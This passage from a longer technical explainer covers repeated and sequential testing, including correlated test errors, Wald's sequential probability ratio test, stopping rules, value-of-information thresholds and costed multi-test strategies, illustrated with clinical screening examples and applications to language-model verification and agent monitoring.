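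Waiting between tests, as Balayla advises for quantities that fluctuate slowly, helps only if the cause of the error disappears before the true state changes. Haemorrhoids may still be bleeding a month later, while a real infection may have cleared. With data from several intervals, statisticians can model the covariance as a function of the time between tests, which would help a clinic choose how long to wait.

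A different kind of test can help when a lasting trait makes a person repeatedly test falsely positive, which is one reason for using three distinct assays to diagnose HIV. If a second test is as accurate as the one in the persistent-error model but its false positives are unrelated, one positive on each test gives a 76.6% probability that the person has the condition. No number of positives on a single test gives more than 42.2%. The advantage shrinks if the tests share a weakness. For example, if half of the people who always get a false positive on one test also always get one on the other, two positives give only 54%.

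*Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) gives three reasons why even different tests may be dependent. The tests may measure the same thing, as when a patient with pneumonia has both bluish skin and low blood oxygen. The disease may vary in severity, so that mild cases are hard for any test to detect. People without the disease may also vary. In a study of bacterial meningitis, for example, some may have viral meningitis, which causes many of the same symptoms.

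Newman and Kohn illustrate the effect with two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in 5,556 fetuses, about 6% of which had the condition. The signs are a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck, with a likelihood ratio of 7.0, and an apparently absent nasal bone, with a ratio of 27.8. If the signs were independent, having both would give a ratio of 194 and raise the probability from 6% to 92.5%. The observed ratio was 68.8, which gives a probability of 81%. Among fetuses with normal chromosomes, the nasal bone seemed absent in 7.5% of those with the neck sign and 2.0% of the others. Newman and Kohn think some normal fetuses develop slowly, which would produce both signs.

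Even so, the second sign added far more here than the second stool test did in Oxford. Once the neck sign was present, the missing nasal bone added 10.0 decibans, about 70% of the 14.4 it would have added if the two signs were independent. In Oxford, the second positive added 2.6 decibans instead of 9.6, or about 27%. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies concern different diseases, but it fits the expectation that a different test keeps more of its value than a repeat.

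Language-model verifiers, which judge whether a proposed answer is correct, can share errors too. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five calls to verifiers with little dependence between them and five calls to the same verifier. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.80 with the less dependent verifiers and 0.72 with the repeated one, the same as with a single call. The two sets of five calls cost almost the same. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the less dependent verifiers may also have been more accurate individually. Some of the paper's statistics are also impossible. For verifiers from different model families, it reports disagreement on 43% of items and a kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it cannot exceed 0.57 with that much disagreement.

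### Measuring the dependence

The most direct way to measure dependence is to repeat the test on many people whose true state is known from a reference test. Salinas and Stanford suggest comparing the observed probability of the condition after each set of results with the probability expected if the results were independent. A larger gap means a greater departure from independence.

A clinic could also avoid the correlation formulas by calculating a likelihood ratio for every combination of results, as Newman and Kohn do for the two ultrasound signs. The number of combinations doubles with each added test, from four with two tests to sixteen with four, so even large studies may contain too few people with the rarer ones.

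Without a reference test, the calculation needs more results per person. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the information available. With R tests, there are 2R + 1 unknowns (a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, plus the prevalence), and the data provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent proportions. Two tests give only three proportions for five unknowns, so the minimum is three tests, which give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* calls this minimum of three observations per person the "Rule of Three".

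This method assumes conditional independence, though, and three tests leave no information for checking that assumption. Walter and Irwig apply it to three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The estimates suggest that the second radiologist made more false positives and more false negatives than the other two. But Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors by the first and third could also explain the results. With a fourth reading, six proportions would be left over for testing the model. Even then, the model could not distinguish a healthy person who always tests positive from an easily detected case, so the estimated prevalence could be too high.

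If the clinic already knows the test's sensitivity and specificity, it can check for recurring false positives by retesting everyone who tests positive. In the main example, 585 people test positive once. About 106 of them would test positive again if the results were independent, compared with 196 if 1% of healthy people always tested positive. Dependence among people with the condition could account for at most 9 of the 90 extra positives, because only 90 people with the condition tested positive the first time, and 81 of them would be expected to do so again even if the results were independent. Most of the extra positives must therefore be recurring false positives.

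The statistics tutorial *Two imperfect tests* says it is difficult and often impossible to prove that there is no dependence between tests, even when they use very different biological processes. It advises allowing for dependence where the data permit. When no estimate of the correlation exists, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values to see how much the results change.

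A doctor may be able to decide without knowing the exact correlation. In the main example, if the correlation is the same in both groups, the probability after two positives is between 15.4% and 76.6%. Whatever the correlation, a doctor with an action threshold of 4.8% should act and one with a threshold of 95.2% should not. Only a doctor whose threshold lies between 15.4% and 76.6% needs to know more about the correlation. At a threshold of 50%, two positives justify acting only if the correlation is below about 0.12.

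## Deciding after each result whether to continue

A clinic that uses a fixed number of tests runs as many on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. It could instead use a stopping rule, which determines after each result whether to act, clear the case or test again. The best-known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Coleman traces the test to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts for the US government.

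### Wald's two boundaries

The tester first chooses two error rates. One, α, is the probability of acting when the condition is absent. The other, β, is the probability of clearing the case when the condition is present. The tester then keeps a running total that starts at zero:

1. Test once, and add the natural logarithm of the result's likelihood ratio to the total.
2. If the total is at or above ln((1 − β)/α), act.
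3. If the total is at or below ln(β/(1 − α)), clear the case.
4. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In the main example, a positive adds ln 18, or 2.89, to the total, and a negative subtracts ln 9.5, or 2.25. If α and β are both 5%, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. A single positive falls just short of the upper boundary. Two positives in a row bring the total to 5.78, so the clinic acts, and two negatives bring it to −4.50, so the clinic clears the person. One of each leaves the total at 0.64, so the clinic tests again.

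The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test* derives the boundaries with a short argument. Suppose the clinic acts only when the results so far are at least B times as probable with the condition as without it. Every series of results that ends in acting meets this requirement, so the total probability of acting is also at least B times as high with the condition as without it. That total is 1 − β when the condition is present and α when it is absent, so 1 − β ≥ B × α. If every series stops exactly on the boundary, the two sides are equal and B is (1 − β)/α. The lower boundary follows in the same way.

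The average number of tests is roughly the average distance to a boundary divided by the average step:

tests if present ≈ [(1 − β) × U + β × L] / d₁

tests if absent ≈ [α × U + (1 − α) × L] / d₀

Here U and L are the upper and lower boundaries, d₁ is the average amount one test adds when the condition is present, and d₀ is the average amount it adds when the condition is absent. In the main example, d₁ is 2.38 and d₀ is −1.99.

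### A test that is right 70% of the time

These formulas are exact when every result moves the total by the same amount and the boundaries are a whole number of steps from the starting total. If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, a positive multiplies the odds by 7/3 and a negative divides them by 7/3, so one of each cancels out. Only the difference between the number of positives and negatives matters, so 20 positives and 14 negatives shift the odds exactly as much as six positives and no negatives. Someone who finds the six positives more convincing is probably doubting the 70% figure, since results that all agree suggest a more accurate test.

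If the tester stops when one answer leads by k, and each result is right with probability p, then

error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

average number of tests = k × (1 − 2 × error) / (2p − 1)

For a lead of 6, (7/3)⁶ is about 161, so the error is 1 in 162, or 0.62%, and the average number of tests is 14.8. The last column of the table gives the smallest fixed majority vote with an error at least as low, calculated from the binomial formula.

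| Lead required | Error | Average tests | Fixed majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.62% | 14.8 | 37 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 20.0 | 53 |

A fixed vote needs 37 tests to be as accurate as waiting for a lead of 6. A vote of 31 tests would be wrong 0.95% of the time, and one of 35 would be wrong 0.64% of the time. The 37-test vote can stop once one answer has 19 results, which happens after about 27 tests on average. Waiting for a lead of 6 therefore requires 60% fewer tests than a full fixed vote, or 45% fewer if the vote stops once its outcome is certain.

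*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving for an idealised test in which evidence arrives continuously. When both errors have the same limit, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it grows as the limit becomes stricter. It is 51% for an error of 5%, 58% for 1% and 64% for 0.1%. For the 0.62% error mentioned above, the paper's formula gives 60%, which matches the exact count. A 75% saving is hardly attainable, because even 70% requires an error rate of about two in ten million. If the two error limits are very small and very different, the saving can almost disappear in whichever state needs more tests.

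The two leads need not be equal. A clinic might require a lead of six positives to act but a lead of only three negatives to clear someone. The exact formulas in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, give a false-alarm rate of 0.57% and a missed-case rate of 7.8% for this rule. People without the condition would need 7.4 tests on average, half as many as before.

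Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the lead rule to have a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system asked the model repeatedly until one answer led by three, and it completed the puzzle without an error. The model's shorter responses were typically wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, taking one answer per move would produce about 1,000 errors. If errors were independent, a lead of three would reduce the rate to about one in a billion per move. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

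When a question has more than two possible answers, developers often ask a language model a fixed number of times, such as 40 or 64, and take the most common answer. *ConSol* (2025) instead uses Wald's test to decide when to stop asking. *CITE* (2026) points out that the most common answer may be far ahead of each rival and still account for less than half of all answers, so its lead over every rival matters more than an overall majority. These methods establish which answer the model gives most often, which can still be wrong.

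### The fewest tests on average

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved Wald's conjecture that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Any other test whose two error rates are no higher than those of a given sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, both when the condition is present and when it is absent. This result is described in the MIT notes as "unexpectedly strong", since a tester might have hoped to need fewer tests in one state by accepting more in the other.

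The proof assumes that results are independent once the true state is fixed, that every test has the same accuracy, and that the tester knows this accuracy exactly. It covers only the average number of tests, so another rule may well have a smaller maximum number. It also takes the two error rates as given, though sensible rates depend on the harm of each mistake and the price of a test.

### Error rates and the probability of the condition

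Wald's error rates, like a significance level, don't depend on the base rate. With the 70% test and a lead of 6, the clinic acts on 0.62% of people without the condition. If half of those tested have the condition, 99.4% of the people it acts on have it. That share falls to 62% if 1% of those tested have it, and to 14% if one in 1,000 does.

A doctor who wants a certain probability of the condition has to move the boundaries. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, show that the correction is simple. The doctor subtracts the log odds of the base rate from both boundaries, or equivalently starts the total at those log odds instead of zero. Suppose a doctor acts at a probability of 95% and clears people at 0.5%. With the test from the main example, the unbroken runs required are:

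| Base rate | Positives needed to act | Negatives needed to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0 |

Wald's test with both errors set to 5% requires two results of either kind at every base rate. In the bottom row, the risk is already below 0.5% before any test, so the doctor would test only for some other reason.

At a base rate of 1%, a person who tests negative once has about a 0.1% chance of having the condition, so the doctor clears them. In the main example, this sends home the 10 people with the condition whom the first test misses, a tenth of everyone who has it. Some of the others with the condition would test negative later and also be cleared, which raises the share of missed cases to about 11%.

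Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The 0.1% is the risk for a person with a negative result, so it is the one to compare with an action threshold. If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, and clearing this person is still better than treating them. The 10% matters to a screening programme that has committed to finding, say, 99% of cases. Such a programme can't clear people after one negative result, however small their remaining risk.

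### Long runs and strong tests

The number of tests varies widely around the average of 14.8. With the 70% test and a lead of 6, more than half of all series end within 12 tests, but 18% take more than 20 and 2.6% take more than 37. Long series quickly become rare because, after the first few tests, about 22% of the remaining series end with each further pair of tests.

Most clinics would still need a cap. If the clinic stopped at 37 tests and went with the majority, the average would fall slightly, to 14.6 tests, and the error rate would rise from 0.62% to 0.92%. The extra errors come from the undecided cases, in which the leading answer would be wrong about 12% of the time. With a cap of 49 tests, the error rate would be 0.69%.

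The clinic could also leave those cases undecided and refer them for a different test. It would then reach no verdict in 2.6% of cases, and its error in the others would remain 0.62%. *BARS* (2026) takes this approach with language models. It samples answers up to a fixed budget and gives no answer if the budget is too small to meet the error target.

Another difficulty with strong tests is that a single result can carry the total well past a boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. In the main example, with both error rates set to 5%, Wald's formulas give an average of 1.1 tests for people with the condition and 1.3 for those without, but the true average is 2.2 for both. The actual error rates are also much lower than requested, at 0.75% for false alarms and 1.2% for missed cases.

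Overshoot is mostly harmless for accuracy, since the inequalities behind the boundaries keep both error rates here from exceeding 5.3%, but it can lead to more testing than necessary. The 2-of-3 rule, stopped as soon as two results agree, has error rates of 0.725% and 2.8%, both within the 5% limits. It averages 2.1 tests for people without the condition and never needs more than three. This doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz, because their theorem compares tests by their actual error rates, and 2-of-3 misses more cases than Wald's test. Still, with a strong test, a clinic should calculate the exact error rates of a few simple rules instead of relying on Wald's boundaries.

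### When the stated accuracy is wrong

A tester who requires a lead of 6 because the test is supposedly 70% accurate may be using a better or worse test than that. The error changes a great deal:

| True accuracy | Error | Average tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02% | 10.0 |
| 70% | 0.62% | 14.8 |
| 60% | 8.1% | 25.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 36.0 |

The test in the bottom row is worthless, but one answer still eventually leads by six, so the tester announces a verdict. A long series is a warning that the test may be less accurate than assumed. If cases regularly take 25 tests instead of 15, the accuracy is probably closer to 60%.

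With a worthless test, the lead rule also loses its saving over a fixed vote. It needs 36 tests, while a vote that stops when one answer has 19 results takes about 33. More generally, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's test is designed for two exact possibilities, and when the truth lies between them, it can take more observations on average than a fixed plan.

In 1962 Weiss asked which rule would keep the largest average number of tests as small as possible, a question now named after him and Jack Kiefer. Gary Lorden's 1976 answer adds a third possible rate of positive results between the original two. With the 70% test, people with the condition test positive 70% of the time and people without it 30%, so the natural middle value is 50%. The tester stops when the results fit the middle value much better than they fit one of the extremes, and then rejects that extreme. A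 series that stays near half positives soon fits both extremes badly, so it ends earlier than it would under Wald's rule.

### Stopping a fixed test early

With Wald's boundaries, the tester can check after every result whether to stop. Doing this with the critical values of an ordinary fixed-sample test inflates the error rate.

Suppose a study plans to give one person the 70% test 20 times, and will conclude that the condition is present if at least 10 results are positive. A person without the condition has a 4.8% chance of reaching 10. Suppose the researcher also checks the results early, and stops to conclude that the condition is present if at least four of the first five, or at least six of the first 10, are positive. On their own, these early checks have false-positive rates of 3.1% and 4.7%. All three rates are below 5%, but a person without the condition has an 8.9% chance of passing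 at least one of the checks. If the researcher kept adding tests and checking at the 5% level, that person would eventually appear to have the condition.

With a likelihood ratio, by contrast, the chance of ever reaching 20 when the condition is absent is at most 5%, however long the testing continues. As with the e-values in generator-verifier loops, this is because the ratio averages 1 among people without the condition. Early stopping also does not distort the probability of the condition if the doctor counts every result and uses the right base rate and accuracy. Three positives and one negative support the same conclusion whether the doctor planned four tests or stopped because the total crossed a boundary.

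Some stopping rules aim for a precise estimate instead of a decision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models. Evaluators often ask a model every question the same number of times. Under this rule, they instead stop when the range of plausible scores is narrower than five percentage points, or when more data have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine trial evaluations of about 200 questions, each asked 10 times, the rule would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs while changing the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

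Stopping after an early run of failures can miss a rare success, though, and in a safety evaluation that success may be what matters. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the rule treats the range as five times as wide. The lowest score in the nine evaluations was about 5%, so the reported savings don't account for the extra tests this adjustment would require.

### Choosing which source to ask next

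Wald assumed one kind of test, but a company that checks answers with language models can choose among many models, which differ in price, speed and accuracy. Li and colleagues ask which model to query next as well as when to stop. For each model, they measure how much evidence one query adds on average in each of the two states, and then the cost and delay per unit of evidence.

A test can provide more evidence per use when a condition is present than when it is absent, or the reverse. A medical test with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity adds an average of 2.62 to the natural log odds of the condition when it is present, but subtracts only 1.14 when it is absent. A test with 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity adds 1.14 when the condition is present and subtracts 2.62 when it is absent. If the tests cost the same, a clinic should use the first while the condition seems more likely than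 not and the second while it seems less likely.

Li and colleagues prove that this simple policy is close to the best possible when the permitted error is small. An exactly optimal policy may need to query every available model, because near a boundary the best choice depends on how far each possible answer would move the total. But the percentage it saves shrinks towards zero as the error limit tightens, so two well-chosen models are nearly enough, though one may not be. In their example, two models have the same price and speed, but each provides evidence five times as fast in one state as in the other. As the error limit tightens, the cost of using only one of them approaches three times the cost of using both, or 13 times if the harm from waiting grows with the square of the delay.

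They also compare sequential querying with the best plan that fixes the number of queries to each model in advance. When each answer carries little information and waiting is free, the fixed plan costs four times as much. For a single model that is right slightly more than half the time, by a margin e in both states, the approximate numbers of queries are

fixed plan: ln(1/α) / (2e²)

sequential: ln(1/α) / (8e²)

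where α is now the permitted error in either direction. The fixed plan has to be long enough to outweigh an unlucky series, and it pays for that length even when the evidence is clear early.

The factor of four is approached only as the error becomes very small, and it corresponds to the 75% saving that Doerks and colleagues found to be almost out of reach. By their figures, a fixed plan needs about 2.4 times as many tests at an error of 1% and 2.8 times as many at 0.1%. These ratios are still large, and they are more realistic for planning.

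Li and colleagues tested the two-model policy using data from 18 language models. They measured how often each model recognised correct and incorrect solutions in a benchmark of 1,084 labelled solutions to university-level mathematics problems, what it cost and how long it took. They then used these measurements to simulate hundreds of thousands of series of queries. When the harm from waiting grew in proportion to the delay, the two-model policy cost only a few per cent more than a near-optimal policy that could use all 18 models, except at the loosest error limits, where the gap was larger.

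The simulation drew each answer independently, using the model's measured accuracy, although a real model may well repeat its mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two models are enough if errors are independent, but it can't show how often the resulting verdicts would be right.

### When the results depend on one another

Stricter boundaries do not correct persistent errors. Healthy people who always test positive will cross any upper boundary, so if they make up 1% of healthy people, the false-alarm rate cannot fall below 1%, whatever α the clinic chooses.

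Meyerson and colleagues looked for such errors in their million-move puzzle. If errors were independent, they expected the first two answers to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. It fell when they discarded both kinds, perhaps because such answers were a sign that the model had become confused. One move still took 18 rounds of sampling to settle, which suggests a few moves were far harder than the rest.

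When results are dependent, Wald's inequalities for the error rates still hold if the tester uses the likelihood ratio of the whole series, but the formulas for the average number of tests do not. The ratio of the whole series is then not the product of the ratios of single results, so it has to be estimated from data.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. After each step, a separate model scores how well the agent is doing. The scores are strongly related because each one covers all the steps so far. The aim is to detect when an agent will end with a wrong answer, and a false alarm means stopping an agent that would have succeeded.

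The method needs past runs with known outcomes. The researchers use some of these to fit a simple statistical model, which estimates how much more probable a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. If this ratio were known exactly, the user could stop an agent when the ratio reached 1/α. Because it is only an estimate, the researchers use the remaining past runs to set the boundary. They record the highest ratio reached in each successful run and choose a boundary that few of those values exceed. Because they use the highest value, the limit on false alarms holds even when the user checks after every step, however the scores depend on one another. To keep false alarms to 10% with the paper's settings, the remaining runs must include at least 49 successful ones. A few hundred past runs in total worked well in practice.

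Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of problems with three agents. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%, meaning that up to 40% of successful runs could be stopped. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. The new method caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Applying the same kind of boundary to the raw scores, without the likelihood ratio, stopped only 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of failing ones.

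The savings in computing were less impressive. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent normally got 57% right. With early stopping, it got 49% right and generated 84% as much text. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left 48% right. The gain was clearer on another set, where the method kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the text.

The guarantee also applies only if new runs resemble past ones. It limits the share of successful runs that the method stops, but the share of stopped runs that would have failed also depends on how common failure is. If the method stops 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, as above, then 72% of the stopped runs would have failed if half of all runs fail, but only 22% if one in ten does.

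## When another test is worth its cost and delay

Wald's boundaries limit how often a clinic errs, but they don't account for the money and staff time each test takes, or for the risk that a sick patient gets worse while waiting for the result. To decide whether to test again, the clinic needs to know how much the next result is worth.

### The value of one more test

A further test is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected loss from mistakes, before subtracting the price of the test. Suppose that in the main example a false alarm and a missed case each count as a loss of 10, so the action threshold is 50%. Among 10,000 people who have each had two positives in a row, 7,660 have the condition and 2,340 do not, so treating them all causes 2,340 false alarms. If the clinic tests everyone a third time and clears those who test negative, it avoids 2,223 of those false alarms but misses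 766 people with the condition. That is 1,457 fewer mistakes, so the third test is worth about 1.46 per person.

For a doctor who would otherwise act, the formula is

value = (1 − p) × specificity × F − p × (1 − sensitivity) × M

and for one who would otherwise not act, it is

value = p × sensitivity × M − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

where p is the current probability of the condition. If the answer is negative, following the result would do more harm than ignoring it, so the test is worth nothing.

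| Positives so far | Probability | Value of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 1.46 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 0 |

A fourth test has no value by itself because the doctor would treat the patient even after a negative result, which would still leave a probability of 86%. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* prove more generally that free evidence never makes the expected outcome worse for someone who uses it well, and that it has no value exactly when no possible result would change the decision.

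### Looking further ahead than one test

The zero in the top row is the value of one test considered alone. One positive raises the probability from 1% to only 15.4%, which is too low to justify treatment. Two tests together are clearly useful, because two positives do justify treatment, but a clinic that bought a test only when the next result was worth its price would never test anyone.

A clinic can decide whether another test is worthwhile by setting a maximum number of tests and working backward from the last one. For each set of results that could come before the last test, the clinic works out whether to act, clear the person or run that test, and records the expected loss of the best choice. It then uses those losses to evaluate the choice one test earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first test.

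Suppose a test costs $20, each mistake costs $10,000, and the clinic allows three tests. In units of $1,000, a test then costs 0.02 and a mistake 10. After two positives, a third test lowers the expected loss from 2.34 to 0.90, including the price of the test. After one positive, the expected loss is 1.54 if the clinic clears the person and 0.34 if it tests again, because testing again may lead to the third test. Before any test, the expected loss is 0.10 if the clinic does nothing and 0.05 if it starts testing. The next table shows the best plan for each maximum number of tests, applied to the original 10,000 people.

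| Most tests allowed | Missed cases | False alarms | Tests used | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 10,585 | 649 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 10,691 | 497 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 11,233 | 386 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 0.2 | 11,333 | 376 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 11,388 | 347 |

All these plans clear anyone whose first test is negative. Retesting those 9,415 people would cost at least 188 and could save at most 100, since only 10 of them have the condition. At a price of 0.1 per test, the clinic should not start testing, because the first 10,000 tests would cost as much as missing all 100 cases. But someone who already has two positives should still take a third test at that price.

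Looking ahead also changes the advice after three positives. It would take two negatives in a row to change the decision, by lowering the probability to 39.5%. The option of taking a fourth test, and a fifth if the fourth is negative, is worth 0.052 and uses 1.1 tests on average, so the fourth test is worth taking at a cost of 0.02 per test.

In some problems, looking one test ahead is enough to decide whether to test again. *Sequential Decisions* calls this the monotone case, in which once the next test is not worth its cost, no later test will be. One of its examples is a test that either reveals the true state or comes back inconclusive. An inconclusive result changes nothing, so if the first test is worth buying, the clinic should repeat it until it gets an answer. The main example is not monotone, because after three positives the next test is worth nothing, but if the clinic runs it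 anyway and gets a negative, the test after that is worth 0.46.

The notes also describe a game in which a player who looks only one toss ahead plays for too long. Each toss of a coin either doubles the player's winnings, with a small bonus, or wipes them out. One more toss always looks slightly favourable, so the player continues until everything is gone.

### The two thresholds for testing

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* turned the value of a test into two probabilities. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result. Setting the value of a test equal to its price, c, gives both:

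testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × F + c] / [(1 − specificity) × F + sensitivity × M]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × F − c] / [specificity × F + (1 − sensitivity) × M]

Here c should include any harm the test does, such as the risk of an invasive procedure. For the test in the main example, with F and M both 10, the range narrows as the price rises:

| Price of a test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
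|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 81.0% |
| 4.25 | 50% | 50% |

A test is most valuable at the action threshold, where the doctor is least sure whether to act. Its value at that point is 4.25 here, so if it costs more than that, it isn't worth taking for any patient.

The 2013 European guidelines for stable coronary artery disease used a range of this kind. They recommended non-invasive tests for patients with a 15% to 85% probability of disease, because the tests were right about 85% of the time and outside that range would cause more wrong diagnoses than they prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that this range assumes tests cost nothing and do no harm, and that treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as failing to treat a sick one. The formulas give the same thresholds for an 85% accurate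 test when c = 0 and F = M.

The burden of some tests is hard to express in money. For an uncomfortable ultrasound examination of the prostate, Böttcher and Felder rely on a urologist who said they would do at most 10 examinations to find one cancer, even if the examination were perfect. This puts the burden of one examination at a tenth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

The 1980 formulas assume a single test, so the testing range they give is too narrow when a clinic can repeat the test. At a price of 0.02, that range runs from 5.5% to 90.3%, which excludes the people in the main example, whose starting probability is 1%. With unlimited repeats, backward calculation puts the lower threshold between 0.2% and 1% and the upper threshold between 99.1% and 99.9%.

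*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) analyzes the choice between acting now and paying for more information. If a clinic has two possible actions, test results are independent and every test costs the same, the best policy is to keep testing while the probability that the patient has the condition lies between two fixed values, and to stop once it leaves that range.

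*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from a set of MIT lecture notes, shows why. Any fixed plan has one expected loss if the condition is present and another if it is absent, so its overall expected loss is a straight line when plotted against p. If we draw these lines for every plan that includes at least one test, the lowest line at each p gives the best expected loss, and these lowest points form a curve that bends downwards at both ends. At p = 0 and p = 1, testing only wastes money. Testing therefore has a lower expected loss than deciding at once only within a single middle range of p, if anywhere. The same range applies after every result, because money already spent on tests can't be recovered and the same tests are still available.

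An exercise in the notes shows how to find the range of probabilities in which another test is worthwhile. Each mistake costs $20 and each observation costs $1. If p is the probability that not acting is a mistake, not acting has an expected loss of 20p dollars. The best plan with at least one observation has an expected loss of 1 + 5p(1 − p) dollars. The two losses are equal at p = 6.5%, so the thresholds are 6.5% and, by symmetry, 93.5%.

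In *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) extended the underlying property to problems with any number of possible decisions. They showed that if stopping with a particular decision is best at two sets of probabilities, it is also best at every mixture of them.

### When a second test makes matters worse

A free second test does no harm if its result is used well, but requiring two positives before treating can lead to more mistakes. If half of the 10,000 people have the condition, treating after one positive gives 500 missed cases and 250 false alarms. Requiring a second positive cuts the false alarms to 12.5 but raises the missed cases to 950, so total mistakes rise from 750 to about 963. At this base rate, people with a positive followed by a negative still have a 65% chance of having the condition, so the doctor should treat them, but the two-positive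 rule leaves them untreated.

*Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests* (Hershey, Cebul and Williams, 1986) extended the 1980 thresholds to two tests. It compared ten strategies, which differ in which tests the doctor uses, whether the doctor gives them together or in turn, and what the doctor does when they disagree. *The Importance of Considering Single Testing When Two Tests Are Available* (Hershey, Cebul and Williams, 1987) then proved that no pair of tests, given in parallel or in series, is preferable to a single test at every probability of disease.

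The main example shows the pattern. With F and M both 10, a price of 1 per test and at most two tests, the best plans are:

| Probability before testing | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 14.8% | Neither test nor treat |
| 14.8% to 19.1% | Treat if both tests are positive |
| 19.1% to 64.0% | Treat if a single test is positive |
| 64.0% to 85.5% | Treat if either test is positive |
| Above 85.5% | Treat without testing |

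A second test is useful for checking a positive result if the condition was unlikely before the first test, and for checking a negative result if it was likely. If the condition was neither likely nor unlikely, a second test isn't worth the cost and delay for either result.

Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern for two blood tests for prostate cancer. With an action threshold of 26%, the best plan is to require both tests to be positive when the probability of cancer is between 12% and 27%, to use one test between 27% and 44%, and to act if either test is positive between 44% and 63%. The order of the tests affects cost but not accuracy. If both must be positive, the clinic should start with a test that is cheap and rarely positive, since each negative result saves the price of the other test.

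They also show how the number of tests to require for bowel cancer depends on the value of treatment. They assume a 2% chance of cancer and consider three tests: a $19 blood-in-stool test, a $649 stool DNA test and a $1,400 colonoscopy. If treating a patient with cancer does more than 20 times as much good as needless treatment does harm, the blood-in-stool test alone is best. Between 2.33 and 20 times, the doctor should also require a positive DNA test, and below 2.33 times, a positive colonoscopy too. The calculation assumes that the tests err independently.

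For rare conditions, *Optimal Administration of Dual Screening Tests for Detecting a Characteristic* (Geisser and Johnson, 1989) estimates how often each combination of results occurs instead of assuming that the tests err independently. It considers Abbott's and DuPont's HIV antibody tests in Canadian blood donors, of whom about 1.5 in 10,000 carried the virus. Both tests were positive in an estimated 1.9% of uninfected people, about six times as many as independent errors would produce.

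Geisser and Johnson put the cost of transfusing infected blood at $1 million. If the tests were free, the best rule would depend on the cost of a false positive. Below $33, the blood bank should discard blood if either test is positive. Between $33 and $40, it should use only the Abbott test, and above $40, it should discard blood only if both tests are positive. But if each test costs $1 and a false positive costs $25, using the Abbott test alone is cheapest, at $3.79 per donor, even though discarding blood after either positive would be best with free tests.

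If each test costs $5 and each false positive costs $50, the best plan is to give every donor the DuPont test and retest only the positives with the Abbott test. The losses that Geisser and Johnson print for this case match a false-positive cost of $100. At $50, their accuracy figures give a cost of $9.27 per donor for this plan and $9.47 for the DuPont test alone, so adding the second test saves only $0.20 per donor. Fewer than 1 in 100 donors with two positives would be infected, but discarding their blood is still right because transfusing infected blood is 20,000 times as costly as wasting a donation.

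### The harm of waiting

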